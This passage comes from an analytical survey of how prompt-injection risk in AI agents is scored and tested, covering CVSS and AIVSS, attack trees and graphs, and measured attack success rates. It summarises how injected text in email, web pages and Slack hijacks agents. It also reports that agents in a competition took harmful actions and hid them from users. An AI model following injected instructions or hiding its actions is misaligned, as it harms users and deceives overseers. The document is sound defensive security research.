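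At cost level 2, normalizing the text of prompts (for instance, by removing unusual characters) is enough to raise the complexity rating from low to high. CVSS has no higher complexity rating, so the other two guardrails in the package don't reduce the score further. The score would also be the same whether normalization stopped 10% of injections or 99%, so a change in the score after adding a defense reflects the analyst's change of rating and doesn't measure how well the defense works.

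### When a harder route lowers the score

The rule for ties makes some defenses look better than they are. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count a tie as high complexity, but high complexity lowers the exploitability score, so counting a tie as low would be more cautious.

In one of the paper's own examples, an injection requires an ordinary user's account and either of two preconditions, both of low complexity. When the defender hardens one precondition, the injection's complexity, which is tied to that of its preconditions, rises to high, and its exploitability falls from 2.84 to 1.62. But the attacker can still use the other precondition, so the injection is as easy as before.

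Using the majority can wrongly lower a score even without a tie-breaking rule. Suppose an analyst of the healthcare assistant thinks of five more ways to control the prompts, all of high complexity. Six of the ten preconditions now have high complexity, so the injection's exploitability falls to 2.22 and the path's score falls from 7.5 to 5.9. The score should not have fallen, because the attacker has more options and the old ones are no harder.

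The preconditions also don't fit indirect injection. The tree requires the attacker to compromise a user, a computer, a key or a connection before any kind of injection, but someone who plants text in an outside knowledge base doesn't need to compromise any of these. In the five-point study, Nagaraja and Bahsi give a more suitable precondition, that the assistant uses outside resources without cleaning their content.

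If indirect injection had its own branch, with the study's baseline exploitability of 3.89, hardening the five preconditions would leave the overall score at 7.5. Adding human approval would then lower it to at least 6.5. So the conclusion that approval adds nothing depends on where the analyst puts indirect injection in the tree.

### Borrowed flaws

The hijacked computer has the highest exploitability of the five preconditions, so its ratings matter more than the others. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the attack as malware on the user's device, but they borrow ratings for an attack that needs no action from the user. If the malware comes in an attachment that someone has to open, the exploitability falls to 2.84 and the path's score to 6.5, which is "medium". Mapping preconditions to real vulnerabilities makes it easy to see where a number came from, but the analyst still has to decide which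 vulnerability is similar enough.

Even with a perfect match, a CVSS score wouldn't be a likelihood. CVSS rates how severe an existing flaw is, and doesn't estimate whether a given hospital's software has the flaw, whether anyone will attack it, or how often an attempt works. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to approximate likelihood, but a path that scores 3.24 isn't twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 1.62.

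One branch of their tree for leaked records, which scores 7.5, covers attackers who extract patient data that the model memorized in training. This attack can work only if the model memorized such data. None of the four ratings can express that condition, so Nagaraja and Bahsi make it an assumption of the scenario.

### CVSS for single attacks

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had already questioned whether CVSS suits language models. They collected 56 published attacks of seven types and had three language models score each one with CVSS and three other systems. They then averaged the scores and reviewed the models' reasoning.

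Most of the CVSS ratings barely varied between attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed no privileges. Attack complexity varied the most. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that CVSS and the other systems can't distinguish well enough between attacks on language models.

The method may exaggerate the problem, because some of the uniformity may come from the assessors. At one point, a model gave two attacks identical scores and changed them only after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. The final CVSS scores also vary more than the individual ratings suggest. The eight prompt injection attacks range from 5.9 ("medium") to 9.3 ("critical").

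Nagaraja and Bahsi accept the criticism for single attacks but argue that scoring attack paths with CVSS gives meaningful distinctions. Their baseline results don't support this, since 13 of 15 branches have the same score. Taking the highest value at each OR gate hides differences between the scores of single attacks.

The two pairs of researchers also disagree about indirect injection. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rate an early published version as highly complex and dependent on a user's action, which gives an exploitability of 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi give it the maximum, 3.89. Human assessors can disagree about ordinary software flaws in the same way, but here one score is more than twice the other.

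Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding more levels of complexity and accounting for the data the model holds. They would also include success rates, although they admit these are hard to measure.

### CVSS 4.0 and a score for agents

CVSS 4.0 came out in November 2023, but Nagaraja and Bahsi kept version 3.1 because most of the vulnerability records they borrow are rated only in that version. They acknowledge that 3.1 cannot directly represent some problems of language model services, such as agents stuck in loops or prompts that run up costs, and they expect 4.0 to distinguish between the attacks better.

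CVSS 4.0 rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. This suits agents, because an attacker who controls one may do most of the harm through the systems connected to it. Nagaraja and Bahsi expect moving their trees to 4.0 to require only new weights. The move may require more, because 4.0 looks up scores for groups of ratings and no longer multiplies four weights into a separate exploitability score.

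OWASP has developed a scoring system specifically for agents, called AIVSS. The project released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1, on traits such as how freely it acts, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak defenses, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

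In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's ratings add up to 6.5. With a demonstrated attack and weak defenses, the score becomes 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1, which is rated "high".

Limits on the agent can lower its AIVSS score. If a person had to approve everything the assistant does, its autonomy rating would fall from 0.5 to 0 and its AIVSS score to 6.7, or "medium". The effect is much smaller when the CVSS score is already high. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. Reducing the tools rating from 1 to 0 still gives 9.9 after rounding, unless the assessor also lowers the CVSS score to reflect the damage the agent can no longer do.

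AIVSS scores also still cluster. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated "critical" and three "high". An organization that used these scores to decide what to fix first would have seven problems tied at the top of its list, because OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same band as equivalent.

OWASP warns that differences between scores don't measure differences in harm or financial loss, and that nobody should average the scores. It also describes the 0.67 for strong defenses as provisional and plans to adjust it when organizations report how well their defenses work. Until then, every strong defense lowers the score by a third, whether it stops nearly all attacks or only most of them.

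OWASP writes that the unpredictability of agents calls for a shift from exploitability to probability. But the formula has no input for a measured success rate. An agent that follows one malicious instruction in 1,000 could get the same score as one that follows half of them.

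## Using trees and graphs to plan tests of agents

Testers can use an attack tree to plan their work because, unlike OWASP's score for agents, it lets them record a test result at every leaf.

Suppose an attacker can reach a company's agent through an email, a web page or a shared file, and can get data out through an email or a web request, which makes six paths. Testers who have tried four of them can see on the tree which two are left, which is hard to work out from a log of 200 attempts. The tree also shows how many paths each control protects. A filter on incoming email protects two, and a limit on outgoing email protects three. A safeguard that makes the agent treat everything it retrieves as untrusted protects all six, so testers with time for only one control should test that one.

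Before testing a leaf such as "model follows the planted text", testers have to write down what the attacker controls, which version of the model they are attacking, how many attempts they will make and what counts as success.

### A consultant's method

Christian Schneider (not Bruce Schneier), a consultant who sells threat-modeling workshops, has published a method for connecting attack trees to tests of agents. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a February blog post that he has since updated, explains how to find the attack paths. The analyst divides the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents), follows concrete attacks from zone to zone, and then draws trees for the riskiest ones.

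Schneider objects to reviewing each component separately, because every component can pass while an attack still works. His example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. He argues that a typical review would have approved the mailbox, the document search, the model and the tools, because the attack used each of them as designed.

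The April post, *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (Schneider, 2026), adds a way to test the controls on the tree. The tester picks the most important controls and attacks each one without going through the earlier steps. If a control fails, the tester follows every path that depends on it to see whether a later control makes up for the failure. Each node also gets a label for the quality of its evidence, from "assumed" to "regression-tested", which means the control has held across several versions of the system.

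Schneider's example is an assistant that summarizes email:

| Attack step | Control | Why test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions arrive by email | Scan for text that looks like instructions | Not selected |
| The assistant retrieves the email | Trust labels on each source | Several paths meet here |
| Its plan shifts to the attacker's goal | Classifier that checks the plan against the task | Works only some of the time |
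| It opens files | No file access during email tasks | Not selected |
| It sends data out | Approved destinations and human approval | Two controls supposedly back each other up |

He supposes that the classifier misses 15% of attacks and that the approval screen shows the action without the reasons for it. He concludes that an attacker can get from the email to the data, but he skips the fourth step. If the assistant really can't open files during email tasks, the attacker can't steal files, however weak the classifier is. Testing that restriction would probably be quick and could change his conclusion.

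His advice on AND gates is also debatable. He recommends testing the weakest child, because the whole branch is closed if that one holds. If it fails, though, another child may still close the branch. A tester who wants to show that a branch is closed should start with the control most likely to hold.

The numbers in the example are hypothetical. Schneider says he keeps finding incomplete threat models in his own reviews, but he doesn't report how many flaws his method found or how many hours it took, and he doesn't compare it with another method. This is a consultant's advice, some of which is easy to check.

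For example, he suggests 30 to 50 attempts for a rough estimate on a low-impact leaf. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. A measured rate of about 15% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points after 50 attempts and 4 points after 300.

He also warns that automated judges make mistakes. Suppose 2% of attacks get past a control, and the judge recognizes all of them but also wrongly counts 5% of the blocked attacks as successes. The testers will then report a success rate of about 7%.

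### When two passes add up to a failure

Suppose testers send the same 1,000 attacks to two controls separately, and each control stops 850. The number that would get past both depends on which attacks each control missed:

| Attacks that the two controls miss | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| Completely different ones | 0 |
| Unrelated ones | About 22 |
| The same ones | 150 |

The separate test reports are identical in all three cases. If the company requires a path to let through less than 5% of attacks, it would meet that limit in the first two cases and miss it by a wide margin in the third. Schneider warns against simply multiplying the rates because the third case is common enough in agents, where one style of injection may defeat several controls.

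Testers can fix this by recording which attacks got through the first control and sending those to the second. Here that means sending 150 attacks, which is much less work than repeating the whole test. Testers should also write new attacks aimed at both controls together, because a real attacker would.

Testing controls one at a time can miss failures that appear only when the whole system runs. A tester who attacks the approval step directly may show the reviewer a suspicious email on its own. In the real system, the same email might arrive as the fortieth request of the day, with a reassuring summary written by the hijacked agent. Such tests also leave out the agent's memory of earlier sessions and the order in which it uses its tools. Schneider recommends also testing the riskiest paths from beginning to end.

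### Graphs that software builds

Drawing the paths by hand gets harder when several agents pass work to one another. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, which generates attack graphs of computer networks, to multi-agent systems. The analyst lists facts about the application: which agents take the user's input, which agents exchange data, what tools and outside services they can reach, which model each one uses, and which safeguards are missing. A database adds known weaknesses of the models. Its 44 records covered 37 model versions and came from three papers and the researchers' own attacks.

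MulVAL then applies rules to these facts. One of them, in simplified form, is:

```
An agent can be made to fetch hostile content if    [AND]
|-- the agent before it is open to prompt injection
|-- that agent passes data to it
|-- its model has a matching weakness in the database
`-- it can reach the internet
```

A rule works like an AND gate, and two rules with the same conclusion work like an OR gate. The program produces a graph and a list of paths ranked by risk. To rank the paths, it multiplies the success rates recorded for the weaknesses along each one. This assumes the steps are independent, which is doubtful in the two case studies because every agent used the same model, GPT-4o mini.

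The case studies were a trip planner with three agents and an email responder with five. In the first, a planted web page led the planner to send a traveler to a dangerous place. In the second, an attacker's emails made the responder reveal its instructions and then private messages. The graphs contained all the attacks that Gandhi and colleagues had demonstrated. The researchers had written the rules for these same scenarios, so the result shows that MulVAL can represent these attacks but leaves open whether it would find new ones.

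This can mislead a defender. For example, the rule for stealing messages requires the responder's instructions to leak first, because the attacker in the demonstration extracted them and used them to plan the theft. If the company fixed that leak, the theft would disappear from the graph, although an attacker who guessed how the system worked could still try it.

Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues (2026) report a third application in the version of *ATAG* that came out in June 2026.

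*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) presents AgentHeLLM, a tool for finding attack paths in car assistants that communicate with other companies' agents. The analyst draws the people, agents and data stores, connects them according to who can read, write or send messages, and marks the attacker and the target. AgentHeLLM then returns a ranked list of paths.

It searches separately for a way to plant malicious text and a way to make the victim read it. In one real flaw, the text sat in a public Slack channel until a user's request made a coding agent read the channel. A tester can therefore split one vague leaf of the attack tree into two precise ones: whether an outsider can write to the channel, and which ordinary requests make the agent read it.

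AgentHeLLM treats every connection as equally easy to exploit, so it ranks attacks by the number of actions they take, without accounting for how likely they are to work. Its developers haven't yet validated it on production systems.

If a company gives one of its agents web access, the analyst can add that fact and rerun either tool to find every path this opens, including paths through other agents that a person might overlook. A graph also shows a shared step once, while a hand-drawn tree may need several copies. However, the analyst has to describe the system in detail, and someone has to write a rule for each kind of attack. Many of the facts come from an agent's configuration, but only a test can show whether a filter works well enough to count as a safeguard, and ATAG needs that result before it can generate the graph.

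For a single agent with a few tools, a hand-drawn tree is probably enough. Software makes more sense when there are many agents or the permissions change every week. Gandhi and colleagues leave for future work how well their program scales to larger systems.

### A tree that guides the attacker

Trees can also guide an attacking language model. In *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a fixed tree of 30 techniques from a public MITRE catalogue. After each step, the model had to choose the next step from a short list. The targets were ten practice machines on a training site, with 103 subtasks in total.

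The comparison program, PentestGPT, also uses a tree, but the model draws and updates it. These are the shares of subtasks completed:

| Model | Fixed tree | Model's own tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 72.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75.7% |

The fixed tree helped the two weaker models a lot, as they otherwise kept repeating steps they had already finished. With the tree, GPT-4 completed only three more subtasks and gained none on the two hardest machines, but it needed about a third as many queries. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, so the gain in completed subtasks may have shrunk further.

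This is good evidence that a fixed plan helps a weak attacker stay on course, but poor evidence about testing agents, because the language model was the attacker and the targets were ordinary computers. The tree also worked by restricting what the attacker could try, which is a drawback in a security test because real attackers can use techniques that aren't on the tree. For this reason, Nakano and colleagues expect programs with more freedom to do better eventually, although they still see a use for fixed trees in audits of one specified threat.

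*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) gives an attacking program a MulVAL graph of its target. The paper evaluates how well the software builds the graphs and leaves a full analysis of the attacking program to later work.

### Testing from lists and layers

Most red teaming doesn't use a tree. *STAR* (2024) points out that testers with no plan tend to return to weaknesses they know or can easily exploit. More attempts don't necessarily help. The simplest remedy is a list of threats. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a program that fills in a grid of risk categories and attack styles, so an empty cell shows what is missing, much as an untested leaf in a tree does.

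The entries on a list can overlap, however. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* examines ten categories from an OWASP list and finds that seven describe methods of attack, two describe consequences and one mixes the two. A tester could tick both "memory poisoning" and "sensitive information disclosure" after a single attack that used one to cause the other, and never test whether memory poisoning can lead to an unauthorized payment. With a tree for each attacker goal, these two attacks would appear in separate trees.

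Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, organize testing by layer instead. Each layer needs its own kind of evidence:

| Layer | How testers establish a flaw |
|---|---|
| Servers and other infrastructure | Match software versions and exposed files against known flaws |
| Tools and add-ons | Analyze the code and descriptions |
| The agent's behavior | Interact with the running agent |
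| The model | Make many attempts and count the successes |

Testing layer by layer is useful for trees too, since one path may involve all four layers. A tester can settle a leaf about an exposed server with one check, while a leaf about the model following an injection needs repeated attempts. But testing each layer separately doesn't show how the results combine. A password in an exposed file may look like a minor problem if the tester doesn't notice that it opens the agent's database.

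Yang and colleagues' software has 1,443 rules for known flaws in 75 AI components. They point out that such counts "describe scope, not effectiveness", and the same is true of the number of leaves on a tree. Schneider finds paths first, then goes through a seven-layer list to see what he has missed.

### Measuring coverage

Testing every leaf of an attack tree covers only the attacks in the tree, which may be a small part of what an attacker could do. Other measures of coverage have the same weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories the tests trigger, so one success in each category gives a perfect score no matter how many flaws remain.

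A model that succeeds less often can still cover many attack paths. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o mini fully exploited the target in a comparatively low 56% of runs, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs. That makes it useful for finding as many paths as possible.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what existing safety tests leave out. They turned the failures in each set of tests into safety rules, added the rules to the agent's instructions, and generated new situations with the same tools. They counted a situation as uncovered if the agent still did something unsafe. With three inexpensive models, the uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78% across 12 environments.

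Most of these situations involved an ordinary user and an ambiguous request, with no attacker. The measure also depends on how well the model follows rules. For the same original tests, the uncovered share in the email environment was 56.4% with GPT-4o mini and 9.8% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues don't claim to measure absolute completeness, because the possible unsafe situations are unlimited.

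In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the human professionals found 49 flaws in total, but each person found only 3 to 13. Most of the flaws were each found by just one or two people. A company that hired only one of these professionals would have missed at least 36 flaws.

A team can use this kind of overlap to estimate how many flaws it missed. Suppose Anna finds 12 flaws and Ben finds 10, with four in common. Ben found a third of the flaws Anna found. If he also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30, and together they have found 18 of them.

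The estimate assumes that the two testers searched independently. If both follow the same tree, they may find eight of the same flaws. The estimate then falls to 15, and the 14 flaws they have found between them appear to be nearly all there are. A team that uses a tree should therefore let some testers work without seeing it.

### The closest comparison so far

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a map of attack paths helps people find flaws in agents. Its software reads an agent's code and builds a graph of the agent's components, suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards. It looks for paths from something an attacker controls to a dangerous operation, and a language model then writes a test for each path. A flaw counts only if the test triggers it in the running agent and a security expert confirms it.

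On five coding agents, the software tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 flaws. It took about three hours and 20 minutes, or roughly 13 flaws an hour. Lv and colleagues also compared it with two other tools on two agents:

| Agent | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The tools differ in much more than the graph. Agent Audit reads code without running the agent, AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, and AgentLens can hold a conversation of up to five turns. Lv and colleagues give running times only for their own tool, so the table can't show which tool finds the most flaws per hour.

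AgentLens found fewer flaws in Aider when it kept its list of suspected weaknesses but lost the paths connecting them. This is a better test of the graph because it is close to comparing a graph with a list, although it covers one agent and the tester was a program.

Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15, while the same language model working alone found none in one run and two in each of two others. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five coding agents. AgentLens can rank paths by length and by the severity of their weaknesses, but they tested every path it kept, so they didn't find out whether testing the highest-ranked paths first saves time.

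As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of similar teams testing the same agent for the same number of hours, some with an attack tree and others with a plain list. We therefore have no measurements of whether trees improve coverage or help testers find more flaws per hour.

Such an experiment would need testers of similar skill, because human attackers vary widely. It should also count hours or money rather than attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, which doesn't make them worse attacks. The organizers would also have to plant flaws in the agent beforehand so that they could count the ones both teams missed.

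## Measured attack rates and incident records as inputs

Testers can attack a leaf 300 times and assign it the resulting success rate. Few agent owners have the resources to do this for every leaf, so it would help if they could use values from published tests. Researchers, governments and AI developers have published many such tests, but the reported success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to nearly 100%, partly because testers count attacks, attempts and successes differently.

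### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, which many later tests reuse. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, and while carrying it out reads an injected instruction, such as sending money to the attacker. A program then checks whether, for example, the money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because the injection might hijack it too. The first version combined 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 test cases.

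The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents of the time, but the rate varied widely across environments and attacker goals. With GPT-4o, attacks worked in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. They never worked for one travel goal, which was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two. These models are long out of date, but the environments are still in use.

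AgentDojo's original attacks were generic, and a model can become resistant to them without becoming resistant to new ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports a test of this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. Because the model was the same throughout, a leaf value of 0.11 would have reflected the weakness of the old attack more than the agent's resistance to hijacking.

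Defenses show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defenses that reword the prompt had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injections, and succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four filters.

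How often attacks succeeded also depended on whether the attacker knew about the defense. One defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it and 95% when the attacker did.

The 95% rate comes from an attack program that writes candidate injections, checks how they score, and improves them over many rounds, so it isn't the chance that one malicious email will work. The figure suits a leaf about a determined attacker who can practice on a copy of the system. It would greatly overstate the danger from someone who sends a single untested message.

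### Two public competitions

Competitions provide far more attack attempts than a laboratory can. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted two large ones with support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the follow-up.

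| | First competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The two competitions counted different things, although the last row looks consistent. In the first, participants could attack directly or indirectly, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke its own rules. In the second, all attacks were indirect, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

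Even within one competition, the measured success rate depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions and report an average of 12.7%, which combines 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. In the follow-up, participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it to the judges. Successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. An analyst estimating the chance that a single attempt works should use the 3.2%.

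The follow-up's rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert's own rate could well be higher than the average.

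### One attempt and a hundred attempts

If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some tests measure repeated attempts directly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks at three numbers of attempts:

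| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent | If 37% of targets never gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The independence assumption fits the measurements fairly well at ten attempts but badly at 100. The last column shows a simple alternative, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. Three measurements can't prove this explanation, because other mixtures of easy and hard targets would fit them too. Better attacks might also break some of the 37%.

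The measured 63% happens to equal the result for 100 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success. An analyst who knew only the figure for 100 attempts and assumed independence would therefore infer a 1% chance per attempt, but the benchmark measured 4.7%.

The difference matters when choosing a defense. Suppose one filter halves the attacker's chance of success per attempt on every breakable target, and another makes half of the breakable targets safe. Both lower the one-attempt rate from 4.7% to about 2.4%. Over 100 attempts, the first lowers the chance of at least one success only from 63% to 62%, while the second lowers it to about 32%. A company that tested each defense with single attempts would find them equally effective.

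Repeated attempts were not fully independent in other tests either. When CAISI repeated attacks on five goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every independent attempt had a 57% chance of success, the attacks would have achieved practically all the goals. An average of 80% would result if, for example, repeated attacks always eventually achieved four of the goals and never achieved the fifth.

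In the follow-up competition, attackers made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect them to have broken about 30. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which probably explains part of the gap.

Assuming that repeated attempts succeed independently is sometimes fairly accurate. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 attacks from the first competition and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, they broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they broke nearly all of them for most models. If attempts were independent, a 20% success rate with one attempt would rise to 89% with ten. The attacks had been chosen because they had worked before, so few of the attempts were hopeless.

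Real attempts aren't independent because they all face the same model, which keeps the measured curve below the calculated one. Attackers also learn from their failures, which can push the measured curve above it. An analyst who needs the value for 100 attempts should therefore look for a test with 100 attempts rather than calculate it from a test with one.

### Results for 2026 models

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. VentureBeat reports figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that uses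 the model for both jobs could therefore need a leaf value near zero for the coding agent and above 0.5 for the agent that operates the interface.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by the company's automated red-teaming model. Indirect injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, the most resistant of three versions. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate, so an analyst who used the headline figure for direct attacks in chat on a leaf about email would greatly underestimate the risk.

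Anthropic's results have improved on some tests and not on others. Its June 2026 system card reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that other results in the same card showed the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticized Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

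Buyers can't directly compare these numbers across companies because the companies use different injection tests, as VentureBeat found when it reviewed the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta side by side. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these numbers need checking.

### Which layer stopped the attack

An attack can fail because the model refused or because other software blocked the action, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) proposes separating them by recording everything that passes between the agent's software and its model. Each attack then has one of four outcomes: the model refuses, the model does part of the task and stops, the model tries to do all of it but the software blocks it, or the attack succeeds.

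Han chose attacks that would produce all four outcomes, so the study's own percentages aren't suitable as leaf values. The classification is useful, though. Here are invented results for two agents:

| Outcome of 100 attacks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 85 | 25 |
| Model does part and stops | 5 | 5 |
| Software blocks the action | 0 | 60 |
| Attack succeeds | 10 | 10 |

Attacks on agents A and B both succeed 10% of the time. In an attack tree, an attack succeeds only if the model attempts the whole task and the software allows it. The probabilities of these two steps are 0.10 and 1 for agent A, and 0.70 and about 0.14 for agent B.

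Suppose both owners switch to a cheaper model that attempts the whole task in 70% of attacks. Agent A's success rate rises to 70% while agent B's stays at about 10%, a difference the owners could not have predicted from the original success rate.

The denominator matters here too. Han defines the interception rate as a share of all attacks, which is 60% for agent B. The leaf for the software should use the share of attacks that reached the software, which is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

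### How bad a success is

CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and serious consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do much more damage than the harmless email. The 57% average gives equal weight to a success at any of these goals.

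Several researchers have proposed grading successful attacks. Han describes *Beyond ASR*, which ranks attacks by the severity of the action they reach, and other work that records how long an attack lies dormant or estimates the operational loss. An analyst can do part of this by drawing a separate attack tree for each goal. Partial successes are harder to represent in a tree. In AgentDojo's travel case, an agent that emailed out the personal information but didn't book the hotel would count as having resisted the attack.

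A grade from one deployment may also be wrong for another. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Rates for later steps

Most research concerns the injection itself. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with the agent's inputs, including prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with its actions, such as misusing tools or escaping a sandbox. Analysts therefore have much less data for the leaves later in an attack.

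The follow-up competition provides one such rate, because its judges checked separately whether the agent took the harmful action and whether its answer concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. Multiplying the two gives the overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed the action in about 24% of the attempts where it took it.

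Multiplying the two rates is correct here because the second covers only attacks that had already passed the first step, as a sequential AND requires.

AgentDojo offers a way to separate two other steps: the injection taking control of the agent, and the agent completing the attacker's task. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. Suppose an agent completes a task 50% of the time when the request comes from its user and 20% of the time when it comes from an injection. If hijacking doesn't change how well the agent performs the task, the injection took control in about 40% of cases, and the agent then failed in half of those.

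This means a leaf value can go out of date when the model changes. A new model might be just as easy to hijack but finish the attacker's task nearly every time, which would double the attacker's success rate to 40%. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection had worked.

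### What a success costs the attacker

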